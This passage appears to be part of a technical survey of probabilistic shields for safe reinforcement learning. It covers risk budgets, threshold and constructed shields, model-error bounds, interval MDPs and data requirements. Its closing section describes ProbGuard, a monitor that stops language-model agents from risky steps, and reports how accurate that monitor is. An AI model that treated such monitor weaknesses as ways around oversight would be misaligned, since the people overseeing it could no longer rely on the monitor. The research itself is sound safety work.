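and b(s′) ≥ U(s′) for every s′

where U(s′) is a proven upper bound on the minimal risk V(s′), from one of the sound algorithms described earlier. In a bad state U = 1, so a transition to harm always uses up budget equal to its full probability.

These two conditions ensure that, from a state with budget b, the probability of harm within n steps is at most b. This is true for n = 0, because a bad state has a budget of 1 and any other state has no harm within zero steps. If it is true for n − 1 steps, then the probability of harm within n steps is at most the average of the budgets b(s′), which is at most b. Since the bound holds for every n, it holds for the whole run. Unlike the bounds for thresholds, it does not depend on the number of decisions.

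The agent must also always have a permitted action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore require that applying the recursion for V to U once does not increase U in any state. The agent can then always take the action that looks safest under U and give each possible next state s′ the budget U(s′). The average of these budgets is at most U(s), and therefore at most b.

In the three-state chain with ν = 0.2, the agent starts in state 1 with a budget of 0.2. The risky action causes harm with probability 0.1, so the budget for state 2 must satisfy 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · b(2) ≤ 0.2, which gives at most 0.111. A risky action in state 2 would need a budget of 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the agent is careful in state 1, it keeps the full 0.2 for state 2 and may take the risky action there. Either way, the risk of the run is 0.19. An absolute threshold of 0.2 would have allowed both risky actions,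 raising the risk to 0.271.

The agent may also choose at random, in which case its possible actions have to stay within the remaining budget only on average. After one risky action, the remaining budget of 0.111 is slightly more than the 0.1 that the careful action needs, so the agent can take the risky action again with a probability of up to 12.3 percent. At that maximum, the risk of the whole run is exactly 0.2.

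In the five-state example, the agent can give the left state a budget of 1 and the right state a budget of 0, or the other way round. It may then go in the state with budget 1 and must stop in the state with budget 0. The two agents that meet the limit can therefore carry out their plans, but no agent can give both states a budget of 1.

### What the budget costs in reward

With U = V, the best policy under this shield earns as much reward as the best of all policies that meet the limit. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much reward can be lost if U is too high. Let e be the largest error of U in any state, and g the gap between the limit and U in the starting state. If the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B, the loss is at most

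2B · e / (e + g)

With a gap of 0.04, this is 0.5 percent of B when the error is 0.0001 and 40 percent when the error is 0.01, so a precise table is worth the extra computing time.

If the shield uses a reduced, safety-relevant model, this result also requires that the history of that model determines the full state. In PAC-MAN it does, because the player's past positions show which dots it has eaten. The bound on harm holds without this condition.

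A good policy under the shield may still be hard to find, because the agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act, and the number of budgets grows with the number of possible next states. To make this manageable for a neural network, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limit each choice to two actions. The network outputs a preferred action and an alternative, and the shield takes the preferred one as often as the budget allows. In state 2 of the chain, this rule produces the 12.3 percent.

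Their experiments used six environments, with limits on the risk of an episode that ranged from 0.001 to 0.05.

| Environment | States | Steps per episode | Limit | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 40 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb | 81 | 100 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 2 | 900 | 250 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 600 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
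| Pac-Man, one ghost | over 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

In media streaming, the agent must keep a buffer of data packets from running empty but may use the fast connection in at most half the steps. In the colour bomb grids, it must reach a coloured zone without stepping on a bomb, and in the bridge grids, it must get past a field of lava.

The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and testing. In the colour bomb and bridge grids, it also reached the highest possible reward or came close. It usually learned slightly more slowly than the same algorithm without a shield, and much more slowly in the bridge grids, where the unshielded agent headed straight for the goal while the shielded one had to find the bridge or a way around the lava.

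PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation, two common methods that build the limit into the learning objective, learned to avoid harm but failed to maximise reward in any environment. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspected that such strict limits slow these methods down, so they repeated the comparison with a limit of 0.5. Constrained policy optimisation then succeeded in the colour bomb and media streaming environments, though much more slowly than the shielded agent, while PPO-Lagrangian still failed.

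The limit applies to each episode separately, so training that counts as safe can still include some harm. The Pac-Man agent trained for at least 500 episodes, and a limit of 0.01 would allow an average of five collisions over 500 episodes.

### Simpler ways to divide the budget

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the risk-budget shield with *RECREG*, which replaces the declared budgets with a sequence of thresholds. Both methods used exact transition probabilities.

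| Environment | Limit | Reward, risk budget | Reward, *RECREG* | Measured risk, risk budget | Measured risk, *RECREG* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.04 | −25.96 | −21.36 | 0.010 | 0.049 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.05 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.022 | 0.000 |
| Colour bomb, version 2 | 0.01 | 19.05 | 26.29 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.01 | 0.966 | 0.995 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

Two of the measured risks exceed the limit, but by no more than about the margin of error that Goodall and Belardinelli report. *RECREG* earned more reward in every environment, which they attribute to its simpler set of actions. In the bridge, colour bomb and Pac-Man environments, its policy also met the limit, so the risk-budget shield must have allowed an equally good policy that the learning algorithm did not find.

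Goodall and Belardinelli also discuss how to update a single remaining budget during a run. Subtracting the full action risk at each step counts the same future dangers repeatedly. In the chain with a limit of 0.2, being careful twice would use up the whole budget before state 3, although the risk of the run is only 0.1. They therefore subtract only the risk of immediate harm and adjust what remains of the budget to account for the agent having survived.

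This update is less cautious, but it can break the limit if it gives every surviving next state the same budget. Suppose the budget is 0.05 and an action leads to state A or state B, each with probability 0.5. In A a risk of 0.08 is unavoidable. In B the agent can choose between no risk and a risk of 0.04. The lowest risk after taking the action is 0.5 · 0.08 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.04, so the shield allows it. With a budget of 0.05 in both states, the shield has to use the fallback in A and allows the risk of 0.04 in B, so the total can reach 0.5 · 0.08 + 0.5 · 0.04 = 0.06. The condition b(s′) ≥ U(s′) prevents this because it requires a budget of at least 0.08 in A, which leaves at most 0.02 for B.

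The repair is to share out the surplus equally instead of the budget. If h is the probability that the action causes immediate harm, every other next state receives

b(s′) = U(s′) + (b − Σ_t P(t | s, a) · U(t)) / (1 − h)

or 1, if that is smaller. In the example, A receives 0.09 and B receives 0.01. In the chain, the rule gives the same 0.111 as before. It satisfies both conditions, so the run bound holds, and it needs nothing from the agent except the proposed action. A designer can therefore put it around an agent that has finished training. By the impossibility theorem, it must sometimes interfere with an agent that meets the limit. In the five-state example, it gives both sides a budget of 0.5 and blocks an agent that always goes on the left and never on the right.

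*ProSh* (2025) extends risk budgets to agents that learn without a model. Its two conditions hold only approximately, and its budget limits the expected discounted cost, in which later harm counts for less, rather than the probability of harm. For example, if harm has a cost of 1 and each step reduces its weight by 1 percent, harm that is certain to occur after 300 steps has a discounted cost of 0.049.

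All the budget rules that bound the whole run depend on the minimal risk for the rest of the run, which a lookahead check with a short horizon cannot provide. At the entrance to the tunnel with the hidden shaft, a five-step check would return a minimal risk of 0, and the robot could enter with almost any budget. The shield therefore needs stored upper bounds on the minimal risk, or a check that always reaches the end of the mission.

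### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues designed two shields that also keep a running total but do not require a plan from the agent. The two shields differ in their assumptions about the branches the run did not take.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have made the safest choice on all of those branches. For each choice, it calculates how far the action risk exceeds the minimal risk and multiplies the difference by the probability of the path that led there. It allows a choice if the sum of these products, including the new one, is at most ν − V(s0), where s0 is the starting state. In the chain with ν = 0.2, this limit is 0.1. A risky action in state 1 adds 0.09. Another in state 2 would add 0.9 · 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the sum to 0.171, so the shield blocks it.

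In the chain, this works as well as a risk budget because only one path avoids harm. It fails in the five-state example. Going on the left uses 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, which is just within the allowance, and going on the right uses the same amount. The shield therefore allows both, and a policy that does both is certain to cause harm.

The failure gets worse as a model branches more. After ten steps with two equally likely outcomes each, each path has a probability of 1/1,024. Even an action certain to cause harm then adds less than 0.001 to the total probability of harm, so the shield would probably allow it on all of those paths.

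The optimistic shield never interferes with an agent that meets the limit. But it guarantees only that some such agent could have made the choices so far, which is much weaker than a bound for the whole run.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have made the most dangerous choice on every other branch, so the agent must first make safer choices than this worst case before the shield allows it to take risks. In the chain, the maximal risk from state 1 is 0.271, which exceeds the bound of 0.2. Being careful in state 1 lowers the maximal risk to 0.19, and the agent may then take the risky action in state 2. But the shield blocks the risky action in state 1, even for an agent that would be careful afterwards and have the same total risk of 0.19.

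This shield keeps every agent within the limit. It intervenes only if the agent's choices so far could have come from an agent that exceeds the limit. In a model with many branches, this is almost always true, because each choice, safe or risky, affects the agent's overall risk only in proportion to the probability of the path leading to it.

### Shields built from recorded choices

A shield can also fix in advance the branches on which risk is allowed. In the five-state example, it can permit "go" on the left and forbid it on the right. This keeps every agent within the limit, and permitting anything more would let some agent exceed it. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated and prove that one exists for every MDP. There are usually several saturated shields, which permit different agents. Heck and colleagues give no general algorithm for computing one, but they show how to move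 towards a saturated shield step by step.

Their constructed shields start by permitting only actions with minimal risk. An algorithm then goes through a log of an agent's choices, each recorded with the history that led to it. For each entry, it adds the choice to the permitted list, computes the highest risk that any agent could reach by following the list, and removes the choice if this risk is above ν. In the five-state example, adding "go" on the left raises the highest risk to 0.5, and the choice stays on the list. Adding "go" on the right would raise it to 1, so the algorithm rejects that choice.

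The order of the log matters because an unimportant early choice can use up risk that a more useful choice would have needed later. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early entries with another shield.

The offline version builds its list before deployment. The online version starts with an empty log and extends the list after each episode. Despite its name, it is not a lookahead check. It blocks a risky choice the first time an agent proposes it, then permits that choice from the next episode on if the choice fits within the limit.

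Updating the list at every step, instead of waiting for the end of an episode, breaks the guarantee. Suppose the list for the five-state example is still empty. If the run goes left and the agent proposes "go", the shield adds this choice to the list, calculates a highest risk of 0.5 and permits it at once. If the run goes right, the shield does the same there. Each update is correct on its own, but every run ends in harm. Updating the list only between episodes avoids this because the same permissions then apply to all branches of a run.

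A memoryless constructed shield ignores the history and either always or never permits an action in a given state. It needs less data, since one log entry covers every visit to the state. However, it cannot permit an action only when earlier actions were cautious. In the chain with ν = 0.2, it can permit the risky action in state 1 or in state 2, but not in both. A shield with access to the history can permit the risky action in either state and block only taking it in both.

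| Shield | Keeps every agent within the limit | Never interferes with an agent that meets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only actions with minimal risk | yes | no |
| Relative or additive threshold | no | no |
| Optimistic | no | yes |
| Pessimistic | yes | no |
| Constructed, with or without memory | yes | no |
| Risk budget | yes | yes, if the agent declares how it divides the risk and U = V |

### How much freedom the guarantees leave

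Heck and colleagues tested all of these shields except the risk budget on the corridor, the power-management model and the two drone models. In power management, the agent has to serve as many requests as possible before the battery runs out. For each model they used a greedy agent that ignores safety, a cautious agent and one that acts at random. They set three limits per model, which makes 36 combinations.

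With the additive threshold, the risk exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. The clearest case is the greedy agent in power management, whose risk without a shield is 0.479. At limits of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, no single choice added enough risk for the additive shield to block it, so the risk stayed at 0.479.

The next table shows the risk of the run and, after the slash, the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted.

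| Model and agent | Limit | Minimal-risk actions only | Additive threshold | Constructed offline | Constructed, memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy | 0.01 | 0 / 77.1% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.010 / 79.2% | 0.009 / 79.4% |
| Power management, greedy | 0.05 | 0 / 77.1% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.050 / 84.8% | 0.044 / 84.4% |
| Power management, greedy | 0.2 | 0 / 77.1% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.097 / 90.8% | 0.155 / 92.4% |
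| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0 / 2.0% | 0 / 2.0% | 0.100 / 20.2% | 0 / 2.0% |
| Large drone model, greedy | 0.05 | 0 / 16.0% | 0 / 16.0% | 0.050 / 25.6% | 0 / 16.0% |
| Large drone model, greedy | 0.2 | 0 / 16.0% | 0.139 / 91.5% | 0.200 / 74.3% | 0 / 16.0% |
| Small drone model, random | 0.05 | 0 / 72.2% | 0.052 / 83.9% | 0 / 72.2% | 0.006 / 74.9% |

With a strict limit, shields that guarantee the bound restrict the agent almost as much as a shield that allows only minimal-risk actions. In power management, the constructed shields permitted only about two percentage points more than that shield at a limit of 0.01, and 14 to 15 points more at a limit of 0.2.

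The additive threshold can also happen to do better than the offline shield. In the large drone model with a limit of 0.2, it kept the greedy agent within the limit and permitted 91.5 percent of its choices, while the offline shield permitted 74.3 percent. Another agent might break the limit under the same threshold, so a designer can rely on such a result only after computing the worst case for every agent.

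Whether memory helps depends on the model. In the corridor and the large drone model, the memoryless shield often permitted no avoidable risk. In power management, it did about as well as the offline shield or better. In the small drone model, the memoryless shield helped the random agent while the offline shield did not, probably because such an agent rarely repeats a whole history.

Heck and colleagues built each offline shield from a million steps of the same agent that they then tested. A different agent would still stay within the limit, but the shield would permit fewer of its choices. In most cases, much less data is enough, since the share of permitted choices was close to its final value after about 40,000 steps. The online shield, which started without data, was usually only slightly stricter than the offline one. For the greedy agent in power management at a limit of 0.05, the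 online shield permitted 83.9 percent of choices, compared with 84.8 percent for the offline shield.

In all 36 combinations, the pessimistic shield permitted almost no actions other than those with minimal risk. The optimistic shield permitted almost every action, and its measured risk clearly exceeded the limit in 18 of the combinations.

The true risk under the optimistic shield may be higher still, because Heck and colleagues estimated it from simulated episodes of 50 steps. In the small drone model, this shield allowed every choice the random agent made, so the agent acted as if it had no shield. Its risk was 0.27 in the simulations, but a model checker found a risk of 0.962 over an unlimited run. The figures for the online shield come from the same kind of simulation, so only the proof supports the claim that it keeps the limit beyond 50 steps.

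## How model error changes the guarantee

The bounds on a whole run hold only if the shield's model is accurate. Real models use probabilities estimated from data and leave out details their designers judged unimportant. The resulting errors affect stored shields and lookahead checks alike, because both apply the same recursion to the same model. A lookahead check has an advantage only where it can use new observations.

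### Five kinds of error

| Error | Example | What new observations can do during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong probabilities | Wind displaces a drone more often than the model assumes | Improve the estimate, but only after many repetitions |
| Missing transition | A door that stayed open during data collection can close | Reveal the transition only after it has happened |
| Merged states | The model ignores whether a robot carries a load | Help only if the model has a separate state for each case |
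| Misread current state | A sensor reports a blocked aisle as free | Correct the reading if more sensor data arrive before the decision |
| Changed behaviour | A forklift driver starts to prefer another route | Show at once where the forklift is, but reveal the new habit only after many trips |

Recalculating after an observed move, as the Snake shield does, removes uncertainty about where the other agents are but doesn't correct wrong probabilities for their next moves. If new data change the probabilities, a lookahead check can use the new values at the next decision, while a stored shield needs a new table. This difference hardly matters for a small model, since computing a new table may take less than a second.

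### How wrong probabilities add up

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. If harm and safety are the only outcomes, and a model gives harm a probability of 0.002 when the true value is 0.003, the distance is 0.001. If the distance between the true distribution P and the model's distribution P̂ is at most η for every action in every state, the model's n-step risks are off by at most nη.

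The proof is by induction. For n = 0 there is no error, because the true and modelled risks are both 1 in bad states and 0 elsewhere. For n > 0, the error in an action's risk has two parts:

Q_n(s, a) − Q̂_n(s, a) = Σ_s′ (P − P̂)(s′ | s, a) · V̂_{n−1}(s′) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · (V_{n−1}(s′) − V̂_{n−1}(s′))

The first part comes from the wrong probabilities at this step, and its size is at most η because all risks lie between 0 and 1. The second part is an average of errors from later steps, each at most (n − 1)η, so the total error is at most nη. Taking the minimum over actions cannot increase the error, so the same limit holds for V_n. The limit also holds for any fixed policy, which makes it useful for run bounds.

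With η = 0.001 and N = 100 steps, the error bound is 0.1, which is close to the true worst case. If every step carries a 0.001 chance of harm that the model omits, the true risk over 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095, while the risk computed from the model is 0. With this error bound, a risk-budget shield with a limit of 0.05 guarantees only that the true risk is at most 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15.

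A shorter horizon reduces the error of a single check, since a five-step risk is off by at most 0.005. But the environment can deviate from the model at each of the run's 100 steps. An absolute threshold of λ = 0.0005 would keep the risk over 100 decisions at about 5 percent if the model were accurate and the agent never needed the fallback. With η = 0.001, the true chance of immediate harm can be 0.0015 per decision, which adds up to 14 percent over the run, regardless of how far ahead the check looks.

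For risks without a time limit, the expected length of the run replaces N. Suppose each step from a state leads to harm with probability 0.0001, ends the run safely with probability 0.0001, and otherwise stays in that state. The true risk is 0.5. If the model gives harm a probability of 0 and a safe end a probability of 0.0002, η is only 0.0001, but the modelled risk is 0, an error of 0.5. The run lasts 5,000 steps on average, and 5,000 · 0.0001 is exactly this error.

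### Interval MDPs and robust shields

An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. A robust shield assumes the most harmful probabilities that the ranges allow:

Q(s, a) = max over P in the ranges of Σ_s′ P(s′) · V(s′)

To find the maximum, the algorithm first gives every next state the lowest probability in its range. It then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the riskiest next state and filling each range to its top before moving to the next. The agent still chooses the safest action, so V(s) is the minimum of these maxima over the actions. Model checkers such as Storm and PRISM support this calculation, which works for both stored tables and lookahead checks.

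In the three-state chain, suppose the data show only that each chance of harm, estimated at 0.1, lies between 0.08 and 0.12. The risky action in state 2 then has a worst-case risk of 0.12 + 0.88 · 0.12 = 0.226 and a best-case risk of 0.08 + 0.92 · 0.08 = 0.154. With a threshold of 0.2, a robust shield blocks the action because it uses the worst-case risk. An optimistic shield, which uses the best-case risk, allows it, as does a shield that uses the single estimate of 0.19.

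The risk budget also works when transition probabilities are given as ranges. In their robust version, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require the average of the next states' budgets to stay within the current budget for every set of probabilities in the ranges. Each state's budget must also be at least that state's worst-case minimal risk. The earlier proof then applies unchanged, so the limit on the whole run holds for every model within the ranges.

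### How much data the ranges need

Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier for sampled futures, also gives the width of a range. After n observations of an action in a state, the true probability of a given outcome lies within h of its observed frequency, except with probability β, if

h = √(ln(2/β) / (2n))

For h = 0.01 and β = 0.000001, n is about 72,500 observations per state-action pair, so a model with 10,000 pairs would need about 725 million. If each pair has two outcomes, the chance that at least one of the 20,000 ranges is wrong is at most 20,000 · 0.000001 = 0.02.

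Even this much data leaves a large error for long runs. With two outcomes, a half-width of 0.01 means η can be as large as 0.01, so Nη can reach 1 over 100 steps. Hoeffding's inequality gives wider intervals than necessary for rare outcomes, which matter most for safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is based on the exact distribution of the counts. The table compares the two methods for β = 0.000001.

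| Half-width or upper limit | Observations by Hoeffding | Observations by Clopper–Pearson, if the outcome never occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 726 | 138 |
| 0.01 | 72,544 | 1,444 |
| 0.001 | 7,254,329 | 14,502 |

If an action causes no harm in 72,544 observations, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.01 on the action's chance of immediate harm, and Clopper–Pearson gives 0.0002. An agent that repeats the action 100 times has a worst-case risk of 63 percent under the first bound and 2 percent under the second.

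Neither method can show that a transition does not exist, because the upper limit on its probability never reaches 0. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by assuming the designer knows which transitions are possible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also offer a weaker assumption, that every existing transition has at least some minimum probability p_min. Once the lower limits of the observed outcomes add up to more than 1 − p_min, no other outcome is possible, because less than p_min of the probability remains. Under this assumption, the algorithm has to allow for a transition between any two states, which makes 4 million possible transitions in a model with 1,000 states and four actions. Keeping 95 percent confidence across all of them takes only 30 percent more observations per pair than β = 0.000001 does, because the number needed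 depends on β only through a logarithm. The guarantee can fail if p_min is set too high. If p_min is 0.001 and a harmful transition has probability 0.0001, the shield may ignore that transition, which can add 1 percentage point to the risk over 100 steps.

### A claim in two parts

A safety claim based on a learned model therefore has two parts, for example: "We have 95 percent confidence that the ranges contain the true probabilities. If they do, every run has at most a 1 percent probability of harm."

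The 1 percent limit on harm applies to each run separately, while the 95 percent confidence applies once, to the data used to build the shield. If the ranges are wrong, they are wrong for every robot that uses the shield, every day it operates. Before anyone collects the data, the chance of harm in a single run is at most 6 percent, which is the 5 percent chance that the ranges are wrong plus the 1 percent limit. But this figure does not show that a whole fleet could run on the same faulty model.

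Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested robust shields on two versions each of media streaming, colour bomb and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 observations per state-action pair. The robust shields met the required safety level. Shields built from single estimates of the probabilities often missed it when data were limited, although they earned high rewards. In the slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples gave probability ranges so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit. As the samples grew, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities.

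The measured safety levels come from 15 test episodes for each of three training runs. Even 45 episodes without harm would only rule out a risk above about 6 percent, so the guarantee depends on the proof. The researchers took their observations from a simulator that they could set to any state. In practice, the guarantee would apply to the simulator, and someone would still have to show that the simulator matches the real environment.

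### Shields from a fixed data set

Many designers have only old records and can't collect more. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* builds an interval MDP from such records and blocks actions whose worst-case risk exceeds a threshold. The learning algorithm then uses only the permitted actions to improve on the policy that produced the records. At a chosen confidence level, every permitted action meets the threshold in the true environment, but this doesn't limit the risk of a whole run.

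The experiments covered four environments, with 1,000 repetitions for each setting. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a Pac-Man maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1 percent of shielded runs scored better on average than the unshielded runs overall, for every data set size.

The statistical guarantee was probably weak in that maze. With four actions per state, at least 472,000 ranges must all be correct with 90 percent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a half-width of 0.28 even after 100 observations of a state-action pair, far larger than the threshold of 0.01. Where no action passes, the shield allows the safest-looking action and any others within 0.01 of it, and the theorem no longer applies. The good results therefore suggest that the ranking of actions was useful even where the risks were very uncertain.

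When the researchers applied the shield directly to the old policy, its score fell in some environments as the data set grew. The additional data narrowed the ranges, which lowered the worst-case risks, so more actions passed the same threshold. The wide ranges had acted as an extra safety margin, and a designer who collects more data may need to lower the threshold to keep that margin.

### Updating the shield while the agent learns

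*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Brorholt and colleagues, presents a method that starts with no data. The designer specifies which transitions are possible, and the program estimates their probabilities from the agent's experience. After every 1,000 episodes, it re-estimates the model and computes a new shield from it.

The researchers compared three estimators. The first gives each outcome a single probability, starting with equal values and moving towards the observed frequencies. The second uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a range for each probability. The third, which they used by default, starts with a wide range and narrows it with each observation, giving new data more weight if they contradict the current range. Its ranges are usually narrower than the Hoeffding ranges but have no stated confidence level. All three estimators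 approach the true probabilities if the agent tries every action often enough.

A robust shield can keep the agent from exploring because it assigns the same risk to an action the agent has never tried as to one that has often caused harm. The agent may then keep to the first acceptable route it finds. In the aircraft environment, robust shields did not always lead to safer policies than optimistic ones. The agent visited its first route often, which narrowed the ranges there and made the route look safer than unexplored alternatives. Optimistic shields let the agent look for better routes, but they allowed almost every action at the start.

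The agent takes a random action in 5 percent of steps to keep exploring, whether or not the shield permits that action. When the researchers restricted these random actions to permitted ones, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. But allowing forbidden actions removes any strict guarantee during training. A 20-step episode has a 64 percent chance of including at least one random action.

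In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations in training as a shield with the true probabilities. Training without a shield was generally less safe, most clearly in the crossroads and gravity environments. In gravity, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2 percent of episodes without a shield, in 4.5 percent with the true probabilities and in about 4 percent with the learned ones. The two shields differed mainly in reward there, which was 19.86 with the true probabilities and fell to 8.27 with the learned ones because of uncertainty about the model.

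More frequent updates did not reliably improve the final policies. In "antlion", an ant has to walk around a predator without slipping towards it.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft: unsafe | Antlion: unsafe | Antlion: reward | Gravity: unsafe | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 9.7% | −10.74 | 0.0% | −2.32 |
| 500 | 10.5% | 11.0% | −10.46 | 1.9% | 2.95 |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 5.27 | 3.9% | 8.27 |
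| 2,000 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 6.06 | 8.2% | 12.92 |

Each update changes which actions the agent may take, so the agent has to adapt its policy again. An early update is based on little data and can confine the agent to a poor route. In gravity, later updates gave the agent more time to learn a rewarding but riskier policy.

Repeated updates also weaken the stated confidence, because each new set of ranges could be wrong. A designer who wants one confidence level to cover all ten updates can divide β by ten, which requires about 16 percent more observations when β = 0.000001. The agent's choices determine how many observations each action receives, and a strict proof has to allow for this too.

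### A guarantee that depends on a learned risk estimate

In *ProSh*, which limits a discounted cost without a transition model, a neural network estimates the lowest expected cost that can follow each action. The shield uses these estimates in place of minimal risks when it checks the agent's budget. If Δ is the largest error of the estimates over all states and actions, the expected cost of a run can exceed the budget by at most

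2Δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the factor by which the weight of a cost shrinks at each step. With γ = 0.99, the allowance is 200Δ. If harm costs 1 and ends the run, keeping the allowance below 0.05 requires every estimate to be accurate to within 0.00025. The factor 1/(1 − γ) plays the same role as N in the bound for wrong probabilities.

Δ is hard to establish because it includes states the agent has never visited, and *ProSh* reports no measurement of it. There are proofs that Δ shrinks to zero when the agent learns with a table and keeps trying every action, and for some neural networks under stronger assumptions. In six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each, the method mostly kept costs within the limit. Costs exceeded the limit early in training in some tasks, and sometimes later in the two tasks where a robot had to reach a goal between hazards. These results support the method's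 practical value, but they don't provide a guarantee without a bound on Δ.

### When merging states is sound

A reduced model treats many real states as one. This causes no error if the merged states are all safe or all bad, and if each action has the same probability of reaching a given group of states from any of them. A PAC-MAN model that leaves out the dots meets this condition as long as the ghosts ignore the dots.

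A model that merges states should over-approximate the risk. For each action, it uses the most harmful probabilities found in any state of the group. By induction, the merged risk is then at least as high as the true risk in each of these states, because the worst case over the group is at least as bad as the case of any one member. A bound on the risk of a run computed for the merged model therefore also holds in the real environment. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their risk-budget shield, which may operate on merged states even if the full model has infinitely many states.

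Taking an average instead is unsafe. Suppose a model records a warehouse robot's position but not its load. Crossing an aisle at full speed causes a collision with probability 0.01 if the robot is empty and 0.3 if it is loaded. If the robot was empty on 99 percent of recorded trips, the average is 0.013, and a threshold of 0.05 allows full speed. A robot that later carries loads all day would face a risk of 0.3 at every crossing. More data from the same mix of trips would only make the estimate of 0.013 more precise.

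The sound version assigns a risk of 0.3 to every crossing, so the shield blocks full speed on all trips, including the 99 percent on which it was acceptable. The worst case may also combine dangers that cannot occur together. Suppose a route has two hazards with a risk of 0.1 each, one that affects only loaded robots and one that affects only empty ones. No robot faces a risk above 0.1, but the merged model gives 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19. Recording the load removes both problems but doubles the number of states. A designer can start with a coarse model and split only the groups of states where the shield blocks useful actions.

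### Misread states and changing behaviour

Even with a perfect model, the shield uses the wrong risk if it looks up the wrong state. If each state reading is wrong with probability at most ε, the chance of any wrong reading in N decisions is at most Nε. The shield works as intended until the first wrong reading, so the bound for the whole run rises by at most Nε. With ε = 0.001 and 100 decisions, the increase is at most 0.1. If a sensor can only narrow the state down to several possibilities, the shield should use the highest risk among them.

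A second sensor helps less when both sensors tend to fail in the same conditions. If each misses an obstacle with probability 0.01, both miss it with probability 0.0001 when their errors are independent, but with probability as high as 0.01 when the same fog makes both fail. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, address the same problem in software agents, where a program that detects personal data may fail on some inputs. They compute an upper limit on the probability that an agent breaks a security policy, and this limit holds however the detectors' errors are related.

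Changes in behaviour are harder to handle with data alone. Suppose a forklift turned left in 10 percent of 10,000 observed cases, then its behaviour changed and it turned left in half of the next 1,000. Pooling all the data gives an estimate of 0.136. With β = 0.000001, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range of about 0.11 to 0.16, far from the current value of 0.5. Both this formula and the adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues assume that the probability stays the same.

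Using only recent observations avoids this false precision but widens the ranges. The last 100 turns give a half-width of 0.14 at 95 percent confidence. Reaching a half-width of 0.01 with β = 0.000001 would take 50 days if the forklift turned once a minute. A lookahead check can therefore respond quickly only to large changes in habits.

A designer can instead allow for change in advance by using a robust shield. The proof by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues lets the environment's probabilities change at every step, depending on everything that has happened so far, so the run bound holds under any change in behaviour that stays within the ranges. A designer who expects drivers to change their habits can widen the ranges, but the shield will then block more actions from the start.

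### Markov models of language-model agents

Agents based on large language models carry out tasks by calling tools and reading the results. They usually have no transition model, but their logs contain traces, which record each step. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from these traces. Experts choose a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers forms a state. The program counts the transitions between states and adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the experts consider possible. A model checker then computes the probability of staying safe from each state, and the monitor intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold.

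A Markov chain has no actions to choose from, so the resulting risk describes what happens if the agent behaves as it did in the traces. It is neither an action risk nor a minimal risk. It can trigger a warning, but it can't show which action is safest. It may also become inaccurate once the warnings change the agent's behavior.

Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 traces. They calculated that limiting the error of the safety probability to 0.1 with 95 percent confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 traces for household tasks. A self-driving system would need between 185 and 1,016, using a method that treats transitions missing from the traces as impossible. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes ProbGuard as applying such statistical bounds, but the experiments used too few traces to meet them. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the bounds don't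 cover errors from a poor choice of states.

The household results give some indication of how accurate the chains were. Without a monitor, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older language model, ended 40.63 percent of tasks unsafely and completed the rest. The next table shows what happened when the monitor stopped the agent at different thresholds. The last two columns are calculated from the others, assuming the stopped runs would otherwise have ended as they did without a monitor.

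| Stops if the probability of staying safe is below | Unsafe | Completed | Stopped | Stopped runs that would have been unsafe | Share implied by the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 21.9% | 52% | over 70% |
| 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 37.5% | 51% | over 50% |
| 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 74.5% | 48% | over 30% |
| 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 87.0% | 44% | over 10% |

At the lowest threshold, the chain gave every stopped run a risk above 70 percent, but only about half would have ended unsafely. The chains therefore seem to have overestimated high risks, perhaps partly because of the imaginary observations, though chance may have contributed too. At the highest threshold, the monitor prevented most of the harm by stopping almost everything. Warning the agent instead of stopping it worked better at the same threshold, with 14.07 percent of tasks unsafe and 47.74 percent completed.

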